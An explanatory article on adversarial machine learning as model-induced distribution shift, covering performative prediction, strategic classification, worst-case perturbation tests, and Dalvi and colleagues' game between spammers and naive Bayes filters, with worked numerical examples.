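# Adversarial machine learning as distribution shift: when data change in response to the deployed model

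## What does it mean for data to respond to a deployed model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems whose opponents gain when the systems make mistakes. Its best-known examples concern single inputs, such as a photograph that a program mislabels because someone has altered a few pixels. But the data as a whole can also change once a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail) is in use. People learn what it rejects and change what they send, and after a while the incoming data no longer resemble the data it was trained on. This is a case of distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift often has nothing to do with the model, but in this case the model causes it.

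Email spam is the standard example. An engineer collects thousands of messages, labels each as spam or legitimate, trains a filter on most of them and tests it on the rest. The filter does well and goes live, but some weeks later spam is getting through. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how this happened to early filters built on naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence each word gives for or against spam. Spammers added words typical of legitimate mail and broke up telltale words with stray punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers found others. The original test can still be sound in such a case, because the held-back messages may be a fair sample of the mail people wrote before the filter existed.

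Most supervised learning, which works from labelled examples, assumes that one fixed probability distribution D produces both the training examples and all future examples. Each example is a pair z = (x, y), where x stands for the features (such as the words of a message or the income of a loan applicant) and y for the label. The engineer looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest expected loss on D, where the loss ℓ(z; θ) is a penalty for error. Under this assumption, a test on held-back data gives a fair estimate of future error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe the data-generating process in this formulation as "impervious to any model's predictions". Brückner and Scheffer point out in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that a spammer who takes the filter into account when writing new mail breaks the assumption.

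### Kinds of shift, and their causes

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) clarified a vocabulary in which one word often had several meanings. It defines shift as any difference in the joint distribution P(x, y) between training and use. In covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but P(y|x), the relation of label to features, does not. For example, a lender opens a branch in a younger town, but a borrower of a given age and income is as likely to default as before. In prior probability shift, the class proportions P(y) change but the distribution of features within each class does not, as when an illness spreads but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same features now indicate a different label.

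Reworded spam is mostly concept shift. A message containing the word "meeting" may once have been almost certainly honest, and is less likely to be honest after spammers start adding such words to their mail. But responses to a model can cause more than one kind of shift. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in the home, which correlates with success at school. When parents hear of this and buy books, more households own a hundred books, and owning a hundred becomes a weaker predictor of the child's success. The features and their relation to the outcome therefore change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this double change aside as rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. They also remark that an adversary in spam filtering or network intrusion can introduce any kind of shift,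 which suggests that the double change is less rare where people have a reason to respond.

The kinds of shift above describe what changed, but not why. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) divides shifts by cause. An exogenous shift would have happened whatever model was in use, while an endogenous shift is caused by the deployed model. Either cause can produce any of the kinds above. In the table, the examples of the ageing population, the triage system and the follow-up of patients come from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), and the other examples are invented.

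| What changes | Exogenous cause | Endogenous cause |
|---|---|---|
| Features | A hospital's local population grows older | A system that ranks patients by urgency alters who comes in, and when |
| Class proportions | An epidemic raises the share of sick patients | Spammers abandon a well-guarded mail provider, and its share of spam falls |
| Relation of features to label | A new drug keeps people well who would once have returned to hospital | A model flags patients likely to return, staff follow them up, and they stay well |

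A third term, concept drift, covers any change over time in the data or in the relation between features and labels, whatever its cause. (Some authors use it only for concept shift.) Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) note in *Performative Prediction* that it is therefore broader than endogenous shift. Engineers have methods for handling drift, such as giving more weight to recent examples. Dalvi and colleagues, who went on to model spam filtering as a game, explained that these methods are not enough against spammers because they allow the data-generating process to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier.

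A recession changes the data in the same way whichever model the engineer chooses, so she can compare two candidates on last week's examples. But when the data change in response to the model, last week's examples show how people reacted to last week's model. People may react differently to a new one, and she can't predict how from the old examples unless she also knows something about how people respond.

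### The distribution map and performative risk

Perdomo and colleagues gave this dependence a notation that later work has largely taken over. In place of one distribution D there is a distribution map: for each setting θ of the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of features and labels that follows from deploying that model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

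PR(θ) = E<sub>z∼D(θ)</sub>[ℓ(z; θ)]

The parameters θ appear in both the loss and the distribution, so changing the model changes both its predictions and the data it makes them on. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Saying "I promise" performs the act of promising, and a performative prediction likewise affects the world it describes.

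An invented example shows how much can depend on the second θ. Half of all mail is spam, and the word "free" occurs in 90% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages. A filter that blocks every message with that word makes errors on 6% of the stored mail (5% from spam it lets through and 1% from legitimate mail it blocks). A second filter blocks messages that link to an online shop, which 70% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail do, and its error is 17%. Once the first filter is live, two thirds of the spam that used "free" drops the word, and the filter's error rises to 36%. Spammers facing the second filter keep their links because they need them to make sales, so its error stays at 17%. These errors after deployment are the performative risks, and by that measure the second filter is better, although the first did better on the stored mail.

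The map specifies no mechanism, so D(θ) can describe data shaped by spammers, loan applicants or anyone else. In its basic form it also has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. The person choosing the model generally does not know the map. Even someone who knew it would have to choose what to aim for, since a model that retraining would leave unchanged may not have the lowest performative risk.

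Nor is real shift usually of one origin. Lee and Zrnic write the data at time t as a mixture,

D<sub>t</sub>(θ) = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>) D(θ) + α<sub>t</sub> P<sub>t</sub>

where P<sub>t</sub> is a distribution that the model does not affect and α<sub>t</sub>, between 0 and 1, is its share. At α<sub>t</sub> = 0 the data depend on the model alone, and at α<sub>t</sub> = 1 the model has no influence. P<sub>t</sub> may drift with the seasons or the market, or it may stay constant, in which case it could represent honest senders who write as they always did. The formula is a simplification. It holds the map D itself fixed over time, so a recession that changed how loan applicants react, and not merely what share of the data their reactions make up, would fall outside it.

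### Best responses, and who moves first

Where the people on the other side want something definite, it is possible to say more about D(θ). Hardt and colleagues suppose that a person with features x sees the classifier f and may move to other features x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The best response is the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

that is, the gain from a better decision minus the cost of the change. They score acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so that turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, and a person moves only if the cheapest sufficient change costs less than that. Take the school again, with a rule that admits children from homes with at least 100 books, and let each book cost 0.03 on the same scale. A family with 50 books needs 50 more, at a cost of 1.5, and buys them. At 0.05 a book the cost would be 2.5 and the family would stay as it was. Applying this calculation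 to everyone in the population gives the feature side of D(θ).

The order of moves matters as well. In a Stackelberg game one player commits first and the other replies knowing that choice. Here the classifier's designer commits and the people facing it reply, which allows the designer to plan for the reply. A school that wants only the families who had 100 books to begin with, and knows that books cost 0.03, can ask for 166. A family with 100 must buy 66 more for 1.98 and does so; a family with 99 would have to spend 2.01 and gives up. (The first family has now paid for 66 books it had no use for, which is a real objection to the scheme.)

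The model assumes that the player who responds knows the classifier fully, although mail providers and banks do not usually publish theirs. Hardt and colleagues answer that secrecy is a weak protection, since details leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions. This is a reason to plan for an informed opponent, but it is hardly evidence that every applicant or spammer is one, so how people actually respond needs to be measured.

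### Three kinds of responder

Attackers want harmful items to get past the model. Dalvi and colleagues list spammers, computer intruders, fraudsters and webmasters who manipulate pages to inflate their search rankings. The attacker's gain is normally the defender's loss. Altering an item disguises it without changing what it is, so a reworded advertisement is still spam. Attackers can alter an item only so far, because it must still serve its purpose. A spammer will not edit a message so much that it stops selling the product.

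Other people want a favourable decision about themselves, such as a loan or a college place. Hardt and colleagues call their response "gaming" and describe it as "not dishonest or against the rules". The two sides partly share interests, since both benefit when a good college admits a good student. Hardt and colleagues therefore thought that earlier models, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, were a poor fit. Gaming may also lead to real change, since a borrower who starts paying bills on time to look reliable may become reliable by doing so.

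Other users react with no wish to mislead anyone and no stake in the model being wrong. For example, when a navigation service forecasts a jam, drivers who just want to get home avoid the road, and the jam doesn't form. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) use this as a leading example in *Performative Learning Theory*. They call such reactions "endogenous" and the effects of treatments, such as job training that a model's prediction triggers, "exogenous". In the sense used here, both are endogenous.

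Such reactions can be large in the aggregate. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, using trips estimated from GPS data and routes from services including Google Maps and TomTom. They varied the share of cars following the recommended routes from none to all. In heavy traffic, when every car followed them, the number of road segments in use fell by 3.8% to 14.3%, depending on the city and the service. Carbon dioxide emissions fell when few drivers followed the recommendations, but in Rome, past a certain share, four of the six services raised emissions above the level with no service, Bing Maps by 9.1%. The simulation makes it plausible that cooperative users can shift the data of a whole city. It does not show how far forecasts go wrong when people follow them, because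 the drivers were simulated and the routes were based on typical traffic rather than live conditions.

### Goodhart's law, and why endogenous shift is wider

Economists described a version of this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy, observed that a regularity found in past data is likely to collapse when the authorities start using it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The bought books are a clear example. Goodhart later applied the idea to machine learning himself in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models a prediction rule whose training data are clean but whose features people later manipulate at a cost.

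Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that endogenous shift is not just Goodhart's law under a new name. In their driving-route example, a forecast of the fastest road can become wrong because many drivers take that road, though nobody manipulates anything. The argument works against the law as people commonly understand it, with someone gaming a target, but less well against broader readings. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, only one of which involves an agent with goals of its own. In the "causal" variant, the regulator's own action breaks the regularity, as when someone uses a model of wind speed to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. This is very close to the driving-route example. The four mechanisms also cover cases without endogenous shift. For example, anyone who selects the top scorers on a noisy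 test selects partly for luck, even if the test has changed nobody's behaviour.

A better reason for calling endogenous shift the wider idea, at least in one direction, is that a deployed model can also strengthen the regularity it relies on, whereas Goodhart's law is about regularities that collapse. A video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, so the visitor watches it. A bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak give a more serious example, in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the clinical team withdraws life-saving treatment partly because of the prediction, and the patient dies. Nobody in these examples gamed a measure, and in the last one the shift came from how the hospital used the prediction, not from any response by the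 patient. Anyone who later checked the model against the hospital's records would count the death as a correct prediction.

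## How does this differ from a fixed adversarial perturbation?

Much of adversarial machine learning studies a narrower problem than a population that changes its behaviour. Researchers take one input that a model classifies correctly and look for a small change that makes the model misclassify it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces interest in these inputs to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who changed the pixels of photographs so slightly that people typically saw no difference, yet the classifier gave a new label.

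### The worst-case loss

To test a model this way, a researcher first decides which changes count. Usually these are all perturbations δ no larger than some radius r. For photographs, a common rule lets every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8. The worst-case loss is then

R<sub>r</sub>(θ) = E<sub>(x,y)∼D</sub>[max<sub>‖δ‖≤r</sub> ℓ((x + δ, y); θ)]

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. For each input one finds the permitted change that does the most damage, and then averages that damage over inputs from the original distribution D. A change from a fixed allowed set of this sort is a static perturbation. Finding the true maximum is computationally hard in general, so researchers rely on search algorithms, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later turned out to be weaker than their inventors had reported.

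The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbed inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares 186 models trained this way. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under a standard battery of four attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists two models that both correctly label about 75% of unaltered photographs in ImageNet, a harder collection. Under attacks of at most 4 colour steps, one falls to 38.8% and the other to 53.6%. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe even this "toy" problem as "largely unsolved".

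### Frozen attacks and recomputed attacks

The word "static" can mean two things here, and an invented example shows why they need separating. A filter gives every item a score and blocks those at or above a threshold. Harmless items score uniformly between 0 and 4 and harmful ones between 6 and 10, in equal numbers, so a threshold of 5 makes no errors. Then the senders of harmful items learn the threshold. They will lower an item's score by any amount less than 3 if that gets it through, but no further than necessary. Items that scored between 6 and 8 now score just under 5, while those above 8 keep their scores because they would need too large a change. Half the harmful items get through, so the filter is wrong on 25% of all items.

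The engineer collects the new data, labels them and retrains. Harmless items' scores stop at 4 and the disguised items' scores start just under 5, so she sets the threshold halfway, at 4.5. She tests the new filter on her stored attacks, and it catches every one. These are a frozen attack set, because senders made them against the old filter and they don't change when she changes the filter. But the senders now aim for just under 4.5. Any harmful item that began below 7.5 can reach that score, and 37.5% of harmful items pass. Retraining helped, but much less than she would have concluded from the test on stored attacks.

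She could lower the threshold. At 4, 25% of harmful items get through. At 3, none do, but the filter blocks 25% of harmless items. If both kinds of error count equally, every threshold from 3 to 4 misclassifies 12.5% of all items, and no threshold does better. She cannot find this range using the frozen set, because thresholds of 4 and 4.8 both classify those data perfectly.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the difference depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, there is no fixed distribution to learn. Several published methods for detecting adversarial examples worked only on existing attacks, and researchers broke many of them by designing new attacks against the detectors. Gilmer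 and colleagues think clearer rules about the order of moves might have prevented this cycle.

The worst-case loss avoids the mistake of the frozen set. Only its radius is fixed, and the attacks are recomputed for each model. Formally this makes it a special case of performative risk. For a given model θ, let δ<sub>θ</sub>(x, y) be the permitted change that maximises the loss on the input (x, y). Define the distribution map by moving every input accordingly:

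D<sub>r</sub>(θ) = the distribution of (x + δ<sub>θ</sub>(x, y), y), where (x, y) ∼ D

The expected loss of θ on D<sub>r</sub>(θ) equals R<sub>r</sub>(θ), the average of the largest losses. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same connection using the smallest change that alters the prediction. They also compare adversarial training to repeated small retraining steps on the data induced by the current model, although whether such retraining converges is a separate question.

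A worst-case test and a real response can therefore both depend on the model, but the test's map D<sub>r</sub> makes assumptions that a real response may not meet. It moves every input in the direction that most reduces the classifier's performance, with the same distance limit for all inputs, and it doesn't change the labels or the number of items in each class.

### Who wants to move

With the threshold again at 5, a worst-case test with radius 3 moves half the harmful items below the threshold, as before. The test also raises the scores of harmless items, so those that started above 2 reach 5 and count as wrongly blocked. The test therefore gives an error of 50%, but the real error is 25%, because harmless senders do not try to get their own items blocked.

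Besides inflating the number, the test gives 50% for every threshold at this radius, so an engineer who relied on it would have no reason to prefer one threshold to another. Each harmless item can be paired with the harmful item that scores 6 points higher. The two items can each move almost 3 points towards each other, so wherever the threshold lies, exactly one of them ends up on the wrong side. A threshold of 20, which blocks nothing, therefore scores the same as a threshold of 4.

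The table gives the error, as a share of all items, under different assumptions about who responds. Everyone who responds can move a score by any amount less than 3.

| Threshold | Nobody responds | Only harmful senders respond | All senders try to get through | Worst-case test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 0% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
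| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 50% |

The fourth column ends in zero because, when the threshold is 3, harmless senders with scores between 3 and 4 can lower them slightly and pass, while no harmful sender can lower theirs enough. The same explanation applies to the school that asked for 166 books. A response that the worst-case test counts only as damage can therefore make classification easier.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) puts these cases into one model. Each data point has a number that measures its preference for the positive label, and it moves in best response to the classifier. If all the numbers are 0, this is ordinary classification. If all are 1, everyone wants the same decision, like the families in the school example, and the setting is called strategic classification. If each point prefers the opposite of its true label,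 with strength 1, the model becomes adversarial classification, and a point can make any move that costs at most 1. Preferences may also be mixed. When American authorities set rules for access to COVID-19 tests, some people wanted a test and others did not because they feared losing income.

Allowing arbitrary preferences over labels can make a classifier harder to train. Sundaram and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the features, and assumed that the cost of changing features depends only on the change and not on who makes it. Arbitrary preferences do not raise their upper bound on the number of training examples needed, but finding the classifier with the fewest training errors becomes NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The problem stays tractable when everyone who should get a negative label wants the positive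 one more than anyone who should get a positive label does. The fully adversarial case meets this condition, so the worst-case assumption makes the computation easier, though it may be too pessimistic about people.

### What a move costs, and what it earns

A radius also doesn't measure what a change costs the attacker or how much money the attacker gains. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, consider a payment-fraud detector that uses the amount and the device. It is hard to say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a "small" change, and a fraudster has no reason to care. But the switch costs money, and getting a $2,000 payment past the detector is worth more than getting a $200 one past it. Kireev and colleagues note that early research on evading classifiers used costs, and that researchers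 largely replaced them with distances after the discovery of adversarial examples in image models.

As in a best response, their attacker subtracts the cost of a change from the gain, but goes ahead only if the result, g(x′) − c(x, x′), reaches some margin τ. When the gain is the same for every altered version of an item, the condition becomes

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

The right-hand side acts as a radius, measured in cost instead of distance. The radius varies with what each item is worth, so it is fixed when every item is worth the same.

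This variation matters even if the average stays the same. In the threshold example, the limit of 3 could come from a gain of 3 and a cost of 1 per point. Suppose instead that half the harmful senders gain 5 and the other half gain 1, regardless of their items' scores. A threshold of 3 used to stop every harmful item, but the high-value senders can now bring any score below 8 under it. A quarter of all harmful items get through, and these are the ones worth most to their senders. Kireev and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments, where defences that treated every example as equally important could reduce robustness against attackers for whom some examples were worth more. Estimating the attackers' costs is difficult, but the defender only needs a lower bound, because a system that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher costs.

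### Populations, and moves that repeat

The worst-case test draws an input from the data and lets the attacker alter it, but Gilmer and colleagues note that spammers who send advertisements as pictures often create the whole picture from scratch. The mix of items can also change without anyone altering an item further. At a threshold of 5, half the harmful items get through. If the senders whose items fail give up, and the successful ones send enough to replace them, all the harmful items get through and the filter is wrong half the time. A test that perturbs each stored item separately would miss this change in the mix, even if it perturbed only the harmful items.

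History can matter too. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) replaces the memoryless distribution map with a transition map, so that the new distribution depends on the model and on the previous distribution:

d<sub>t</sub> = Tr(d<sub>t−1</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>)

The same threshold can produce different data depending on which thresholds came before it. Suppose the senders in the example can keep their old disguises and lower an item's score by up to 3 more points each round. A filter whose threshold starts at 3 stops every harmful item. If the threshold starts at 5 and then drops to 3, half the harmful items get through, because their senders have already disguised them to score just under 5 and need to lower the score by only about 2 more points.

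Repeatedly retraining a classifier on recent traffic also lets an attacker target the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes exploratory attacks, which look for mistakes in the finished classifier without affecting training, from causative attacks, which influence the training data. The paper describes a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like in order to spot denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with requests. In the "boiling frog" attack, the adversary adds useless traffic and increases it by a constant factor every week, so that each retraining accepts a little more as normal. Growth of 5% or 15% a week made the detector miss significantly more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took much longer but was harder to notice. The worst-case loss doesn't cover causative attacks because it perturbs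 inputs only after training.

### Do small perturbations fit real threats?

Gilmer and colleagues based their 2018 critique on mismatches like these. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all used the same rules: the attacker receives a random input and may change it by a limited amount. Security was the stated motivation for many of the papers. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and did not find a compelling one.

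Attackers can have easier options than making a small perturbation. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, since their viewers will put up with it. Malware must still work after its author changes it, but it doesn't have to stay close to an earlier version. The size of a perturbation is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible, yet it counts as a large perturbation because so many pixel values change.

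Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-regarded defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed only the background, by any amount, the digits stayed readable but accuracy fell to zero. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle produced an error after a median of six tries.

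They also object that an attacker who may submit anything can send unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, which they call the test set attack. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this attack easier. Bunzel later found that robust models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on such images than undefended models of the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Practitioners seem unconcerned about the standard threat. *Ares* (2022), which introduces a simulator for contests between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which organisations knew of adversarial examples but remarked that the subject "looks futuristic". This is evidence of their priorities more than of their exposure to attacks.

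In the critique, co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed with the others about how to weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack. He argued that for security, the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. In his view, a defender should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a model accordingly. In the comparison he used, one defended model beat the undefended one if attackers using the specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time. This approach is sensible when that share is fixed, but where a weak model draws more attackers, the share depends on which model the defender chooses.

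Other replies do not rely on security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives defence against real attackers as only one of several reasons for the research. Another is that robustness measures progress separately from accuracy. Small perturbations can reduce a model that beats humans on ordinary images to random guessing, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from humans. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give evidence that errors under small perturbations and errors on randomly corrupted images come from the same underlying weakness. If they do, work on one should help with the other, and testing on noisy images is an easier way to check a defence.

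Rando and colleagues defend the bounded test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, and as a rule that let researchers compare methods numerically. The MNIST experiment supports the claim that passing the test is not sufficient. Passing is necessary if the opponent would profit from any error and could make every change in the allowed set. A photograph altered by a few colour steps still shows the same thing, so a model that fails on it is not robust against such an opponent. But in the threshold example every filter fails at radius 3, including one that makes no errors when all the senders act in their own interests, so failure there reflects the choice of radius and opponent more than the quality of the filter.

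### Putting incentives into the worst case

*Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) keeps adversarial training but gives the opponent a utility u(y, ŷ), which is its gain when an item of true class y receives the label ŷ. The opponent picks the change within the allowed radius that maximises this gain. A person tampering with road signs, for instance, gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only". The usual adversary gains from every error, and training against it amounts to preparing for the worst of all possible utilities. The lowest error a learner can achieve against a smaller set of utilities therefore lies between the lowest it can achieve with no opponent and the lowest it can achieve against the usual adversary.

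Ehrenberg and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to measure how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained against an adversary who gains from any error. This adversarially trained network labelled 45.5% of images correctly against that adversary. It averaged 69.9% against opponents who gained from only one wrong label per class, and reached 79.8% with no opponent, compared with 93.1% for an ordinarily trained network. The researchers then trained a network against opponents who gain only when an animal is labelled as a vehicle or the reverse. It labelled 73.4% of images correctly against the hardest such opponent, compared with 67.4% for the adversarially trained network, and also did better on unaltered images. Against an adversary who wanted any error, however, its accuracy was only 33.4%. Training for an opponent's specific aims can therefore improve accuracy, but if those aims are guessed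 wrongly, the network can do worse than one trained against any error.

The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also argues, for a different reason, that adversarial training should not be a zero-sum game (one in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss). Its attacker still aims to cause any error. Training algorithms need a smooth quantity to work with, and an error count is not smooth, so engineers use a stand-in. An attack that maximises the stand-in need not cause the most errors. The thesis therefore gives the two players separate objectives and derives a training method whose exact solution guarantees improved robustness against the best possible attacker.

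*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares a game in which attacker and defender choose at the same time with a Stackelberg game in which the attacker first learns whether the deployed model has a defence. In some of the games, this knowledge alone let the attacker lower the model's accuracy. In a zero-sum game, this can happen only when the defender's best strategy is to choose at random. On CIFAR-10, each side's best strategy was a fixed choice, so the attacker gained nothing from knowing this in advance. The defender's best choice was a defended model, which kept 70.53% accuracy.

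*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of strategic classification and related work, treats part of the field as a robustness problem. One method it describes replaces each reported data point with the worst original that could have produced it. In the threshold example, an item that arrives with a score of 4.9 may have begun as high as 7.9. The survey also explains that the smooth losses used for images often don't carry over, because a tiny change in the rule can make the data jump. When the threshold is 5, an item that starts at 7.9 moves to just under 5. If the threshold drops to 4.8, the sender gives up and the item stays at 7.9.

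All of this assumes that the response does not change the true label. A borrower who really becomes more reliable breaks that assumption, and the worst-case loss cannot account for the improvement because it scores every altered input against its original label. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) studies people who genuinely improve, and notes that it is still an open question whether learning in that setting is connected to adversarial learning in the way that strategic classification is.

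## How do spammers adapt to a filter, and can the filter plan for it?

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues worked out the best way for a spammer to get past a given filter, and then the best filter against a spammer who does that. Both answers rely on strong assumptions about what each side knows. Later researchers replaced some of these assumptions and got different results.

### A filter that adds up evidence

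A naive Bayes filter learns by counting. For each word it compares the share of spam that contains the word with the share of legitimate mail that does, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A word ten times as common in spam contributes +2.3, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail contributes −2.3. The score of a message x is the sum of these contributions plus a term for how common spam is overall:

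log [P(spam|x) / P(legitimate|x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ<sub>i</sub> log [P(x<sub>i</sub>|spam) / P(x<sub>i</sub>|legitimate)]

The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class. An absent word also contributes a little to the score, so adding it changes the score by the difference between its contributions when present and when absent.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In one setting that Dalvi and colleagues tested, the filter's owner gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message delivered and loses 10 for each legitimate message blocked. Blocking a message is then worthwhile only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, which is a probability of about 85%, or 1.7 on the log-odds scale. The spammer gains 20 for each spam message delivered, gains nothing for a blocked one, and loses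 something for every change made to a message. The game is not zero-sum, because the filter's owner doesn't gain what the spammer loses by making changes.

### The cheapest disguise

A spammer whose message scores above the threshold looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that lowers the score enough. Suppose the score must fall by at least 3.0, and the spammer knows three words that lower it by 1.6, 1.1 and 0.7, at a cost of 1 each. The best two words lower it by only 2.7, so the spammer adds all three. The score falls by 3.4 at a cost of 3, and since delivery is worth 20, the spammer gains 17. If the lowest-cost set of changes had cost more than 20, the spammer would have left the message unchanged.

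When every word costs the same, the spammer can add words in order of strength until the message passes. This may not work when costs differ. If a fourth word lowered the score by 3.1 at a cost of 4, choosing the strongest word first would cost more than adding the three weaker words, which cost 3 in total. In general, this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Dalvi and colleagues handled this by rounding the log-odds to whole steps and building up the lowest-cost solution one feature at a time, which gives an answer as precise as the rounding.

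### The filter's reply

The designer who expects this behaviour has to correct only one of the filter's estimates, the probability of seeing a given message from a spammer. Legitimate senders write as before, and the overall share of spam stays the same. Let A(x) be the message that a spammer sends in place of x, which is x itself when no change is needed or worth its cost. The corrected probability of a message x′ is then

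P<sub>A</sub>(x′|spam) = Σ<sub>x: A(x) = x′</sub> P(x|spam)

In words, the designer adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that would have ended up as x′.

In the three-word example, the original message scored 4.7, which is 3.0 above the threshold. The disguised one scores 1.3, so the plain filter puts the odds of spam at about 3.7 to 1 and delivers it. Suppose each of the three words occurs in a tenth of untouched spam and the spammer has no other words to use. By chance, only one in a thousand spam messages with this sales pitch would contain all three. Once spammers use the disguise, every such message does, because a message that already has one or two of the words still needs the rest. The designer should therefore expect a thousand times as much spam of exactly this form. This correction raises the odds to about 3,700 to 1, and the new filter blocks the message.

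The correction can also make the filter more lenient. A spammer who can disguise a pitch should never send it undisguised, so the new filter treats a message that reads like plain spam as legitimate. This lets through some honest mail that the old filter blocked, but it would also let through undisguised spam.

A designer can't list every possible original for every incoming message. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the easiest disguise for some original, it is also the easiest disguise for any version of that original that already has some of the changes. The filter can therefore search for originals by undoing one change at a time. This gives only a lower bound on the full sum, but it worked well in practice and took less than 5 milliseconds per message.

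### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. A program played the spammer under three sets of rules, which let it add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The table gives the errors when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10.

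| Spammer's changes | Plain filter: spam missed | Plain filter: legitimate mail blocked | Planning filter: spam missed | Planning filter: legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Adds words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding twenty words got every spam message past the plain filter. The planning filter reduced the misses to their level before the attack. It recovered less against synonym swaps, probably because they remove incriminating words, which adding words does not. Raising the penalty to 1,000 made both filters less likely to flag messages, and the planning filter then missed 164 messages after word-adding and 229 after synonym swaps.

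The researchers also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a different collection of mail, about conferences and jobs. After they accounted for the difference in the proportion of spam, the results were only slightly worse than with filters trained on that second collection. This ordinary change of data did far less harm than a spammer who had studied the filter.

The planning filter's success depends on what the simulated spammer knew. Each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, and the spammer knows every weight in the plain filter but assumes that filter is the one in use. The figure of 93 therefore describes a case where the designer has anticipated the spammer's changes and the spammer doesn't realize it. The researchers also chose the 20-word budget without measuring what limit real spammers would accept. The method needs clean training data because its corrections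 start from counts of untouched spam, which a spammer could distort by planting messages in the training set.

### Good words that turn bad and good again

Dalvi and colleagues then continued the game on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words. In each round, the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and worked out the best words to add against it. The designer responded with a new planning filter. The game never settled, and the filter's utility alternated between two values.

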